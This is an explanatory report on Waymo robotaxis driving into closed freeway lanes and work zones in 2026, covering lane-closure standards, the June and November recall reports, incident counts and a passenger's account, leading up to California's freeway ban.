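# Waymo robotaxis in freeway work zones and California's November 2026 freeway ban

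## Driverless taxis on freeways, and how a freeway lane is closed

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates driverless taxis that passengers hail with a phone app. Between April and November 2026, some of these cars drove into freeway ramps and lanes that road crews had closed for construction, first around Phoenix, Arizona, and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled its driving software in June and later put the cars back on freeways, where they entered closed lanes again in the autumn. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Regulators call it an incursion when a driverless vehicle drives into a ramp or lane closed for work. A plainer name is a work-zone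 entry.

### The freeway service

Waymo's paying passengers rode only on surface roads for years, until the company began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. No other American robotaxi company had offered driverless highway rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The service ran 24 hours a day and was offered first to riders who had opted in to new features.

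Before the launch, employees and their guests had been riding on freeways for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo's announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), cited millions of miles of freeway driving, and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes further tests on closed courses and in simulation. Customers had to select a freeway preference in the app, and the car took the freeway only if that made the trip substantially faster. In the Bay Area, freeways could cut ride time by up to half.

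Waymo had 2,500 cars at the launch, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). The Bay Area had 1,000 of them, Los Angeles 700 and Phoenix 500, and the other 300 were in Austin (200) and Atlanta (100). The company named Austin and Atlanta as the next cities for freeway rides, and in its *2025 year in review* (2025) it promised further expansion during 2026. A year later, it had added freeway service in Austin and Miami. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted freeway service in five of 13 operating areas. Potter named the same five but put the number of operating areas at 15.

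### How the car drives itself

The sensors, computers and software that drive the car make up an automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. An ADS repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Software identifies objects in the sensor data, such as trucks, pedestrians and traffic cones. It locates the car on a detailed map of lanes, ramps and speed limits, which the company prepares beforehand, and estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. It then computes a path and a speed, and steers, brakes and accelerates the car to follow them.

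If the software cannot find a path, the car can send a request to Waymo's remote assistance staff. They respond to the request or suggest a route around an obstacle, but they do not steer the car continuously. Because their help takes time and a car at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, remote assistance is better suited to a car that has already slowed or stopped than to one in moving freeway traffic.

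Roadworks are awkward for this kind of system because its stored map may include a lane that is temporarily closed. If the highway agency has scheduled and published the work (a pre-planned closure), the fleet operator can route cars elsewhere before they arrive. Otherwise the car has to work out the closure from its sensor data. The software must label each cone correctly and also infer that a row of cones closes a lane.

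### A lane closure, in the order a driver meets it

American road crews close lanes according to a national manual of signs and markings published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Its part on roadworks is *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023). California's transportation department, Caltrans, issues its own edition, which is stricter in places. In both, a work zone runs from the first warning sign to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last cone. Drivers can therefore pass through a work zone lawfully if they keep to the open lanes, but problems arise when a car enters the part that the crew has closed.

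The lengths below come from Caltrans' *Temporary Traffic Control Elements* (2026) and apply to a freeway with 12-foot lanes and 65 mph traffic. The times are calculated from that speed.

| What the driver passes | Length | Time at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| First sign (ROAD WORK AHEAD) to second sign | 2,640 ft | 28 s |
| Second sign (lane closed) to third sign | 1,500 ft | 16 s |
| Third sign (lane ends) to the start of the closure | 1,000 ft | 10 s |
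| Diagonal line of cones | 780 ft | 8 s |
| Empty buffer | 645 ft | 7 s |
| Work space | as long as the job requires | varies |
| Short line of cones at the end | 50–100 ft | about 1 s or less |

These are recommendations, and engineers adjust them to the site. Followed exactly, they give a driver nearly a mile of warning, or 54 seconds, before the first cone. Freeways get this much warning because drivers there expect traffic to flow without interruption.

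An arrow board stands on the shoulder where the cones begin. It is a panel of yellow lamps, usually on a trailer, that form a flashing arrow pointing towards the open lanes. Caltrans' *Typical Applications* (2026) requires one for each closed freeway lane. The large model for fast, busy roads measures eight feet by four, and federal rules require that drivers can read it from a mile away.

The taper, the diagonal line of cones that ends the lane, comes next. At freeway speeds, its minimum length in feet is the lane's width in feet times the speed in miles per hour, so a 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs a 780-foot taper. The cones must be at least 28 inches tall. Caltrans' *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (2026) ("TTC" is temporary traffic control) allows at most 50 feet between them in the taper and 100 feet alongside the work. The looser federal limits are one foot per mile per hour in the taper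 and two feet alongside the work, or 65 and 130 feet at 65 mph.

About 17 cones close a freeway lane in California. They stand about 50 feet apart, while a car is roughly 15 feet long, and each cone is some nine inches further across the lane than the one before. A car that held its lane would hit them. It could easily steer between two cones in slow traffic, but at 65 mph it would have to swerve violently, because it covers 50 feet in half a second. Alongside the work, the gaps are twice as long. Wind or passing trucks can also knock cones over, and one missing cone doubles the gap. Hitting a cone will not stop a car, since the rules require cones that a vehicle can strike without damage. Cones guide drivers, but physical protection requires a barrier, which shorter jobs may not have.

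Caltrans also requires that a person with 20/20 vision be able to see the reflective bands on state highway cones from 1,000 feet at night under high-beam headlights. This test does not measure how well a lidar or a camera detects the cone.

An optional buffer follows the taper. This stretch of closed lane should contain no workers, vehicles or materials. Its suggested length is the distance a driver at that speed needs to see a hazard and stop. With a buffer in place, a car that enters at the start of the taper would take about 15 seconds at full speed to reach the work space, where the people and machines are. A truck with a crash cushion on the back may stand between the car and the work space.

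Caltrans' layout for closing two freeway lanes also requires crews to block the closed lanes at intervals. They must set three cones or two barricades across each closed lane at the end of each taper and every 2,000 feet after that. Three cones spaced evenly across a 12-foot lane leave no gap wide enough for a car, so a vehicle that enters a closed lane should reach a row of cones or barricades within about 20 seconds. LANE CLOSED signs stand at the same interval. At the end of the closure, a short line of cones leads traffic back into the lane, and an END ROAD WORK sign may follow.

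Traffic in the open lanes often passes a closure at close to its normal speed. FHWA advises agencies to lower the speed limit by no more than 10 mph in most cases, because drivers slow down only when they clearly see a need. It also recommends closing lanes on busy highways outside peak hours and considering night work. Congestion is lighter at night, but visibility is worse, speeds are often higher, and more drivers may be tired or drunk. A taxi service that runs around the clock will encounter many closures in those conditions.

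Closing or reopening a lane also takes time, because the crew has to set out the devices and later collect them. Under Caltrans' *Traffic Management* (2026), a chapter of its maintenance manual, workers start with the first sign a driver will see and move forward with the traffic, and nobody enters the closed lane until everything is in place. They remove the devices in reverse order. A driver may therefore pass the warning signs and find few or no cones for some minutes at either end of a shift. Where the shoulder is eight feet wide or less, Caltrans recommends that the California Highway Patrol (CHP) run a traffic break while the crew sets up or removes the signs and the taper. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes or drive side by side to slow or hold all the traffic behind them.

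### A closed ramp

Closing a ramp takes less equipment. Iowa DOT's standard drawing *Ramp Closure* (2013) shows an exit closed with, in order, a ROAD WORK AHEAD sign, an EXIT CLOSED sign, a line of 42-inch orange channelizers (upright markers used like cones) 40 feet apart, and a barricade with a ROAD CLOSED sign. A vehicle with a flashing amber light may replace the barricade. California also puts the ROAD CLOSED sign on a barricade at the point of closure, and Caltrans' *TTC Zone Regulatory Signs* (2026) permits the word RAMP instead of ROAD on some closure signs. Agencies can also announce the closure earlier along the road on a portable electronic message sign.

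The barricade that Caltrans recommends for closing a road has three striped rails and is at least five feet high. It can be as narrow as four feet, a third of the width of a normal lane. Crews may place barricades across the whole roadway, but the manual does not require it, and work trucks need a way in. If crews leave an opening, Caltrans advises making one person responsible for closing it properly at the end of each working day.

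A car heading for a closed entrance ramp may get much less warning than one already on the freeway, because it arrives from a city street. On an urban street with a 35 mph limit, the recommended distance between warning signs is 200 feet, or about four seconds of driving. But a car at that speed can also stop in a much shorter distance, 250 feet compared with 645 feet at 65 mph, according to Caltrans.

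### Who regulates what

The bodies that license driverless cars are separate from the agencies that set the rules for cones and barricades. Three of these licensing bodies matter in California.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It sets vehicle standards and oversees recalls, but it does not approve new models before they go on the road. In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and proposes a repair. When the defect is in software, as in Waymo's case, the company can update its fleet without taking the cars out of service.

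Companies need permits from the California DMV to test and then deploy driverless vehicles on public roads. The DMV can attach conditions to a permit or restrict it later, and it used this power to take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways in November 2026. Its authority ends at the state line, as Potter notes, so it could not restrict the cars in Phoenix. NHTSA oversees vehicle defects in both California and Arizona.

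The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the taxi business, including permission to carry passengers and charge fares. The DMV and the commission divide authority on freeways as they do on city streets, according to Briefly's *In U.S. first, pioneering Mountain View robotaxi company Waymo will take to Bay Area freeways*. Cities and counties have no comparable power. Dave Cortese, a state senator who represents much of Santa Clara County, objected to this lack of local power when the freeway service opened, and called the expansion "a tremendous risk".

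## The June 2026 recall report: thirteen entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars entered work zones at least thirteen times, with six entries in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The main record of these entries is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a four-page form with NHTSA's name in the heading. Waymo wrote the contents because federal regulations require manufacturers to report safety defects. It described the thirteen entries in two short paragraphs, which it left unchanged when it sent NHTSA an amended version on 2 July.

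### Phoenix, 11 and 19 April

The first entry was on Saturday 11 April and the next five were on Sunday 19 April. Waymo wrote that its cars failed to recognise the signs marking ramps as closed, and drove past them into pre-planned work zones on the freeway. It did not give the road, ramp or time of day.

The Arizona Department of Transportation had announced several closures for those two weekends. The table combines the department's *Weekend Freeway Travel Advisory* (2026) for 10–13 April with its advisory for the following weekend, and lists only freeway and ramp closures in force on the day of an entry.

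| Day | Closed freeway and ramps | Hours | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April (one entry) | State Route 51 southbound from Indian School Road to I-10; three on-ramps | 9 p.m. Friday to 5 a.m. Monday | not given |
| 11 April | Ramps from I-17 to Loop 101 westbound; on-ramp at 27th Avenue | 10 p.m. Friday to 5 a.m. Monday | widening |
| 11 April | I-10 eastbound at Perryville Road; two on-ramps | 4 a.m. to 6 p.m. Saturday | pavement maintenance |
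| 19 April (five entries) | State Route 51 northbound from I-10 to Colter Street; all ramps to it from I-10 and Loop 202 | 9 p.m. Friday to 5 a.m. Monday | removal of surface asphalt |
| 19 April | Loop 202 eastbound from Price Road to Arizona Avenue; ramps from Loop 101 southbound | 10 p.m. Friday to 5 a.m. Monday | widening |
| 19 April | Ramps from I-17 to Loop 101 westbound; on-ramp at 27th Avenue | from 9 p.m. Sunday | widening |

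The department also closed a Loop 202 exit ramp at McQueen Road from 18 April and an I-17 entrance ramp at Deer Valley Road from 11:30 p.m. on 19 April, both until mid-June.

Waymo did not match its six entries to any of these closures. State Route 51 is a plausible guess for both dates, since the department closed one side of it each weekend and it is a normal route to downtown Phoenix and the airport. The advisories refer drivers to the department's website for further restrictions, so the table may not include the right closure.

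A fleet operator could have known about these closures from the advisories. Most ran for a whole weekend, and the department published the roads, ramps and hours on a map. Waymo called the work zones "pre-planned" but did not explain whether it had failed to collect the closure notices or had collected them and failed to route its cars around the closures.

Waymo also didn't say whether anything physically blocked the ramps. It mentioned only signs, but standard layouts for a closed ramp also include a barricade or a work vehicle. Steering around a barricade would be a much worse software error than driving past signs onto a ramp the crew had left physically open.

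### The Bay Area, 18 May

All seven Bay Area entries happened on Monday 18 May. The cars were already on the freeway in an open lane when they drove between the cones into the closed lane beside them, entering what Waymo called "active construction". Waymo blamed software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

*Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove into a construction zone that month, said he was on Highway 101 on the way back to San Francisco. Caltrans was working on that freeway at the time. Its *Multi-Asset Rehabilitation & Roadside Safety Project* (2026) describes a $177 million programme of paving, guardrail and drainage work on 101 through San Mateo County, from South San Francisco to East Palo Alto, which began in March. Caltrans announced daytime and overnight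 lane and ramp closures there on 29 April and again on 26 May. If Slade's ride was one of the seven, it most likely entered a work zone in this project. Waymo has not confirmed that, and the other six cars may have been somewhere else.

The Phoenix and Bay Area entries call for different remedies. In Phoenix, the closure lay across the car's planned route, and a car with an up-to-date list of closed ramps would have gone another way. In the Bay Area, the freeway was open and the cars only had to stay in their lane. Knowing about the closure beforehand would have helped much less there, unless Waymo had kept its cars off that stretch.

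The danger to the crew also depends on where a car crosses the cones. A car that crosses in the taper may still have the buffer between it and the crew, but one that crosses further along, where the gaps between cones are wider, can come out right beside them. Waymo did not specify where its cars crossed.

Some press accounts merged the two patterns. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, the vehicles drove past ramp closure signs, cones and flashing lights. Waymo described vehicles passing the ramp signs in Phoenix and the cones in the Bay Area, and did not mention flashing lights.

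Twelve of the thirteen entries fell on two days. Several cars, all running the same software, may have made the same mistake at the same closure, which would suggest that something about the site caused it. Or the cars may have failed at many different closures, which would suggest a more general weakness. Nobody outside Waymo and the regulators can tell which, because the locations are unpublished.

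The clustering also means that the total depends on what is counted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers all thirteen cars in a single entry, *Incident 1547*. Counting days gives three, and counting work-zone entries gives thirteen. Only the count of work-zone entries stays comparable when several cars fail at one site.

### From the first entry to the recall

Two internal bodies at Waymo made the decisions. The Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive. The Safety Board decided on the recall.

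| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One entry in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five entries in Phoenix |
| 20 April | The Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings on the six entries, and restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 1 June | The Safety Board reviews the issue and asks for more information on how the cars perform around construction zones |
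| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 or 17 June | Waymo reports the defect to NHTSA |
| 2 July | Waymo submits the amended report |

The committee first met one day after the five entries of 19 April and nine days after the entry of 11 April. Waymo did not disclose when it learned of the 11 April entry. If staff knew at once, they let the cars continue for another week, and the report mentions no response during that time. If they found it only when they looked back after 19 April, Waymo had no reliable way of noticing that a car had driven into a work zone.

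Waymo wrote that the April restriction lasted until "operational mitigations" were in place, including better awareness of freeway closures, but gave neither an end date nor an area. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, took it to cover only Phoenix. That is a natural reading, since all six entries had happened there, but Waymo did not say so. Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways on 18 May, four weeks after the committee first met, so the restriction had either ended by then or never applied there.

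The May entries do not prove that the April measures failed. Waymo may not yet have introduced those measures in the Bay Area, and even if it had, measures aimed at closed ramps might not have stopped a car from crossing a line of cones.

The committee's second restriction would last until Waymo had identified the root causes and dealt with them. By 22 May, SFist (2026) had reported the suspension for the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets. The Safety Board took another twenty days to decide on a recall, but this delay did not expose road crews to further entries because the cars were already off the freeways.

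The filing date is slightly uncertain. The published form bears a submission date of 17 June, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall the same day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the manufacturer's report to 12 June. Federal rules require a company to report a defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Counting from 8 June, the deadline was 15 June, so only the 12 June date meets it. Waymo may have filed a first version on 12 June and replaced it on 17 June, which would explain both dates.

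In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Waymo said it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", notified state and federal regulators, and decided to file "a voluntary software recall". Waymo acted voluntarily in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered it to act, but the law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect once it has determined that its product has one.

### Which cars the recall covered

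The recall covered 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, produced between 17 March 2022 and 19 May 2026. Waymo's Jaguar cars use this system, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo recalled every system that could drive on freeways without a human, and no others.

On the form, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect. The fault was in shared driving software, so it was present in every car that ran it. The figure does not mean that every car had driven into a work zone or would do so. The thirteen entries amount to about one for every 300 recalled cars.

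Some of the 3,871 recalled cars may not have used freeways. Waymo selected them based on what their software could do, and some may have worked in cities where the company did not yet offer freeway rides. The report does not give the number of freeway miles driven or work zones passed safely, so readers cannot calculate from it how often the cars failed.

The June recall was Waymo's second in just over a month. In May, the company recalled about 3,800 cars because they could drive onto flooded roads, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

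### How much weight the report can bear

The report is good evidence that the thirteen entries happened, because Waymo owns all the cars, holds their data, and had no motive to invent failures. It is similarly good evidence for the dates and the two cities.

The recall report is weaker evidence on nearly everything else. Waymo wrote that a car with the defect may "drive at speed" through a construction zone, but gave no speeds. It did not disclose how far the cars drove inside the closures, how they got out, whether they carried passengers or how close they came to workers. It wrote that such driving "increases the potential for collisions", but did not state whether any of the thirteen cars had hit anything. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in June and again in July. Regulators may know more, since Waymo told Quartz that it had notified them, but neither the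 company nor NHTSA put those details in the recall documents.

In its letter, NHTSA summarised what Waymo had reported and asked the company to check the summary against its own records, so the letter does not independently confirm the report. The Washington Times (2026) gave the right number of entries but attributed the report to NHTSA, which makes Waymo's account of its own failures look like the finding of a federal investigation.

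Other press errors are simpler. A count of eight entries on 19 April is wrong, because both versions of the report list five. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) put the seven May entries in San Francisco, but Waymo placed them in the San Francisco Bay Area, a region of nine counties. The word "pulls" in that headline is also misleading, because the cars stayed in service on surface streets, as the article explains. The recall form could mislead readers in the same way, because the words "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside" appear under its heading for consumer advisories. They seem to be the form's printed options, not a warning that Waymo issued.

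ABC7 San Francisco also wrote of "at least 13" entries, which was more careful than treating thirteen as the full total, as some outlets did. Waymo wrote that its committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May after considering the seven Bay Area entries "and other events", which it did not list. These may be only the six entries in Phoenix, or they could equally include further work-zone entries, near misses, or other freeway problems.

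The repair Waymo promised in June included software for detecting that a car is inside a construction zone, which suggests that the cars could not do this reliably before. This is another reason to treat thirteen as a minimum, because a car that has not recognised a work zone cannot flag its own entry. Waymo would then have to learn of the entry from a passenger, a road crew, the police or a later search of its driving data. It has not disclosed how it found the thirteen.

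## The November 2026 recall report: eleven more entries, and the total

Waymo began returning its cars to freeways with repaired software on 25 June, according to the amended recall report NHTSA published. The cars were not yet back on Bay Area freeways on 30 July, when Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that they would return within days. On 19 November, eight days after the California ban, Waymo filed another freeway recall, number 26E086. It listed eleven more entries, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November.

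### What Waymo reported

The November recall is broader than the June recall, which concerned construction zones. It covers closed freeway lanes in general, including those that police and highway agencies close for crashes, stalled trucks and debris. According to Waymo's description of the fault in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Such an event is a closed-lane entry even if no one was working in the lane.

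In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". Wilkins attributes these words to the California DMV but links them to the recall report, so they are almost certainly Waymo's own.

Wilkins reports that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The word "exposure" suggests the change was meant to keep cars away from closures, not necessarily to help them recognise closures. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Either the change did not cover that closure or it did not work there.

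Waymo's count of eight entries covers 1 October to 6 November. The end date may be the date of the software update rather than of the eighth entry, and the start date may be the date of an entry or the day Waymo started counting from.

Waymo listed no entries for the fourteen weeks between 25 June and 1 October. The June repair may have worked until the software or the roadworks changed. The cars may also have driven few freeway miles over the summer, and their late return to the Bay Area makes this at least part of the explanation. But if 1 October was only the start of a review, Waymo may have left out earlier entries.

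According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole fleet. That is 617 more than in June, when Waymo recalled only fifth-generation systems. Wilkins writes that each of the eight incidents involved both generations, but probably means that the eight included cars of both, since an incident with one car could involve only one generation. If so, the newer hardware did not prevent the problem.

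The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary compiled from press accounts, mentions a report that gave a different number of recalled vehicles, 3,871. That matches the size of the June recall, so someone probably copied the old number.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. That recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal, but Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. Waymo finished the hand-signal software update on 6 November, the date of the closed-lane change, so one release may have contained both.

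Waymo had no finished repair for closed lanes when it filed. Rivers reports that Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. In June, by contrast, it began installing the repaired software eight days after deciding on a recall.

If Waymo filed the report within the required five working days of deciding that it had a defect, it made that decision on 12 November or later, after the DMV had banned its cars from California's freeways. Waymo presumably knew of at least some of the eight earlier entries by 6 November, since it updated the software that day, but it did not issue a recall at first.

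### Where the cars entered closed lanes

Neither Rivers nor Wilkins names a city or road for any of the eight entries up to 6 November. They could equally have happened in Phoenix, Miami or Austin as in California, and the California ban alone doesn't establish where they happened.

It is also unknown how many of the eight entries were in work zones. The three entries on 9 November certainly were, because the lanes were closed for construction, so the autumn total could be anywhere from three to eleven.

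Officials and the press used language that suggests the upper end of that range. Rivers quotes a DMV statement that refers to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Popa's (2026) *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* also describe the events behind the ban as work-zone entries. But the DMV could have called the entries recurring based on the seven in May and three more in November, without counting any of the other eight.

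Waymo's wording, however, suggests that some of the closures had a cause other than construction. In June it wrote of "freeway construction zones", and it could have used that term again in November if all eleven entries had fitted it. Waymo may instead have chosen the broader term so that the recall would cover every kind of closed lane, regardless of where these cars had failed.

### The Burlingame incident

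The autumn incident with the most precisely known location happened on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Three driverless Waymo cars entered a section of the freeway that was closed for active construction. The DMV cited the incident when it explained the ban. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 when it stopped freeway driving.

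Burlingame is on the stretch of 101 covered by Caltrans' San Mateo County project, so the three cars may have entered one of the project's work zones, although other crews also work on the freeway.

At least one of the May entries probably happened on the same road. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* also places Elliot Slade's ride there, and that ride was very likely one of the May entries. Barmann reproduces Slade's 19 May post about it, published the day after the seven Bay Area entries. The safety researcher Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, appears to count the ride among those seven. If both events belonged to the Caltrans project, Waymo's cars failed twice in the same long-running roadworks, with a recall and a software repair in between. Waymo could have foreseen closures there and kept its cars off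 that stretch.

The time between the three entries would also help show whether Waymo could have prevented the later ones. If the cars entered within seconds of each other, Waymo would have had no chance to intervene. If they entered half an hour apart, Waymo could have sent the later cars another way, provided it had noticed the first entry. The Machine Record says the DMV described entries "on separate occasions", which would fit a longer interval or even different days, but this second-hand summary is weak evidence for either.

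### One three-car incident or two

The Associated Press, citing the DMV, dated the Burlingame incident to Thursday 5 November. Other press reports put it in the following week, and Waymo's recall report describes three cars entering a construction closure on Monday 9 November. These may be accounts of one misdated incident or of two incidents four days apart.

In both accounts, three cars were in freeway lanes closed for construction. Two such incidents could have happened within a week, since seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, but a single incident is the simpler explanation.

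The explanations that followed also suggest there was only one incident. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November. If three cars had entered another work zone in California two days earlier, the department would have had a more recent example than Burlingame and a strong reason to mention it. Waymo, too, referred only to Highway 101 when it explained why it was stopping. A separate incident on 9 November is still possible if it happened outside California, or if it was also on 101 and Waymo included it in the plural "encounters".

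Rivers reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone one day before another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. If the three-car incident was on 9 November, the traffic break was on 10 November and the ban came the next day. If it was on 5 November, the traffic break was on 6 November and the DMV waited five days to impose the ban. The DMV might well have acted overnight against an "imminent hazard", but it might also have needed several days to collect information from the company and the police.

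The main evidence for two incidents is the date, which the Associated Press attributed to the regulator. Waymo's software change on 6 November could also have been a response to an incident at Burlingame on 5 November, but by then Waymo had up to eight other entries that could have prompted it.

The Burlingame incident was probably the one that Waymo dated to 9 November, but no source gives both that date and the name Burlingame. If Rivers is right about the order of events, a dated police record of the traffic break would largely settle the question.

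The answer affects the count less than it might seem, because 5 November falls within the period covered by Waymo's eight earlier entries. The table shows the possible counts, assuming every other incident involved one car.

| Date of the Burlingame incident | How Waymo counted it | Cars in the autumn | Known to be in work zones | Cars in the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | as the three entries of that day | 11 | 3 | 24 |
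| 5 November | as three of the eight earlier entries | 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 November | as one of the eight, despite involving three cars | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| 5 November | not at all | 14 | 6 | 27 |

The last possibility is the least likely, because Waymo would have had to omit from a federal report an incident that the DMV had already made public.

### All known entries

Adding the eleven autumn entries to the thirteen from the spring gives 24. The table treats Burlingame as the incident of 9 November.

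| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | Type of closure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix, road not published | 1 | ramp to a pre-planned construction zone | NHTSA |
| 19 April | Phoenix, roads not published | 5 | ramps to pre-planned construction zones | NHTSA |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area, at least one probably on US 101 | 7 | coned-off lanes with active construction | NHTSA; ABC7 for the road |
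| 1 October to 6 November | unknown | 8 | closed freeway lanes, reason unknown | Rivers; Wilkins |
| 9 November | probably US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | lanes coned off for construction | Rivers; Wilkins |
| Total | | 24 | | |

The total of 24 combines fourteen incidents with ten vehicles. Waymo counted "events" in Phoenix but vehicles in the Bay Area, and press accounts describe the first eight autumn entries as incidents and the last three as vehicles. Each incident involved at least one car, so cars entered closures at least 24 times, unless Waymo counted something twice. The true number is higher if any of the fourteen incidents involved several cars, as the Burlingame incident did.

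Only 16 of the 24 entries are known to have been into work zones, 13 in the spring and three on 9 November. The other eight may include cars that drove into a lane closed after a crash. Such an entry could endanger police officers, paramedics and tow-truck drivers as much as a work-zone entry endangers a road crew. But it is weaker evidence about whether the cars recognise roadworks, and construction zones were the DMV's basis for the ban.

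California's share is also uncertain. Six of the entries were in Arizona. At least ten were in California, counting the seven in May and the three near Burlingame, and the total there could be as high as eighteen if it includes the other eight. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* attributes the ban to multiple incidents on Bay Area freeways, which is consistent with either number. Anyone who cites all 24 entries as the record behind the California ban is therefore including at least six from another state.

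Some incidents may be missing from the total, including the "other events" that Waymo left unspecified in June. Entries over the summer could also be missing if Waymo's November count began on an arbitrary date. The car at the traffic break may not be in the total either, because it drove onto the shoulder to get around police, and Waymo may not have classed that as entering a closed lane. If the traffic break was on 10 November, it also came after the last date in Waymo's count.

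Waymo's published count would also omit any entries after 9 November. The California ban did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, and Aguilar Prieto reported Waymo's nationwide pause only on 17 November, so its cars could have kept using freeways in those cities for up to six days after the ban. No entries are known from that period, but the count does not cover it.

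## What passengers, police and video recorded

Waymo wrote both recall reports, so they give only the company's account of how the cars behaved. Passengers, police and other drivers have independently described two of the incidents: a ride through a Bay Area work zone in May, and a car that tried to pass police on Interstate 280 in November. Witness accounts and video can show what a car did, roughly how fast it went and how near it came to people, but not why the software chose that path. They are also a poor guide to how often cars fail, because people rarely post videos of uneventful rides.

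### Elliot Slade's ride in May

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were heading home to San Francisco's Mission District, according to Futurism's *Near Death Experience*. About five minutes into the trip along Highway 101, they reached a work zone. Slade told television station KPIX that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", The Washington Times (2026) reported. In a post on X reproduced by Guessing Headlights, Slade wrote that the car told them to keep their seat belts on, tried to merge and, when it could not, drove through the cones and accelerated. Police followed. The car eventually left the work zone, took an exit and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where the couple got out and Slade took an Uber home.

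Slade's post is dated 19 May and describes a ride "tonight", while Waymo dated all seven Bay Area entries to 18 May. Slade may have written the post after midnight, which would explain the difference. Waymo also restricted freeway driving on 19 May, which makes a freeway ride that evening less likely.

Slade gave much the same account on X and to two television stations. The account is consistent, but it still comes from only one witness.

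Waymo wrote that its software sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Slade described the car trying to move into the lanes beside it, failing, and taking the closed lane, which was free of traffic. That fits Waymo's explanation, but a passenger can't confirm the cause, and a car that had not recognised the closure might have done the same.

The merge also suggests that the car crossed the cones at the taper, where drivers normally have to merge, and so before the buffer.

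Waymo wrote that the cars drove "between" the cones, while Slade wrote that his car "blasted through" them, according to BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*. Both accounts may be true. Slade told Johns that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", so it may have slowed for the merge, passed through a gap without touching anything, and then accelerated. Slade also remembered signs and lights. Waymo mentions neither in its description of the Bay Area entries, so his account adds to the evidence that the crew had marked the closure clearly. The lights could have been on an arrow board, a work truck or a police car.

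Slade put the car's speed at 70 mph, which he may have read from a display or guessed. Waymo gave no speeds. Someone could check his figure against the video if it shows the cones clearly. At 70 mph a car covers about 103 feet a second, so with cones at most 100 feet apart, it should have passed at least one every second.

Moneywatch describes the episode as "20 seconds of terror". If the car spent those 20 seconds inside the closure, it drove at most about 2,050 feet there, assuming a top speed of 70 mph. In Caltrans' recommended layout for 65 mph traffic, the taper and buffer together take up 1,425 feet, so a car that entered at the taper could have reached the work space in that time. But the figure may describe only the length of the video or the worst part of the ride.

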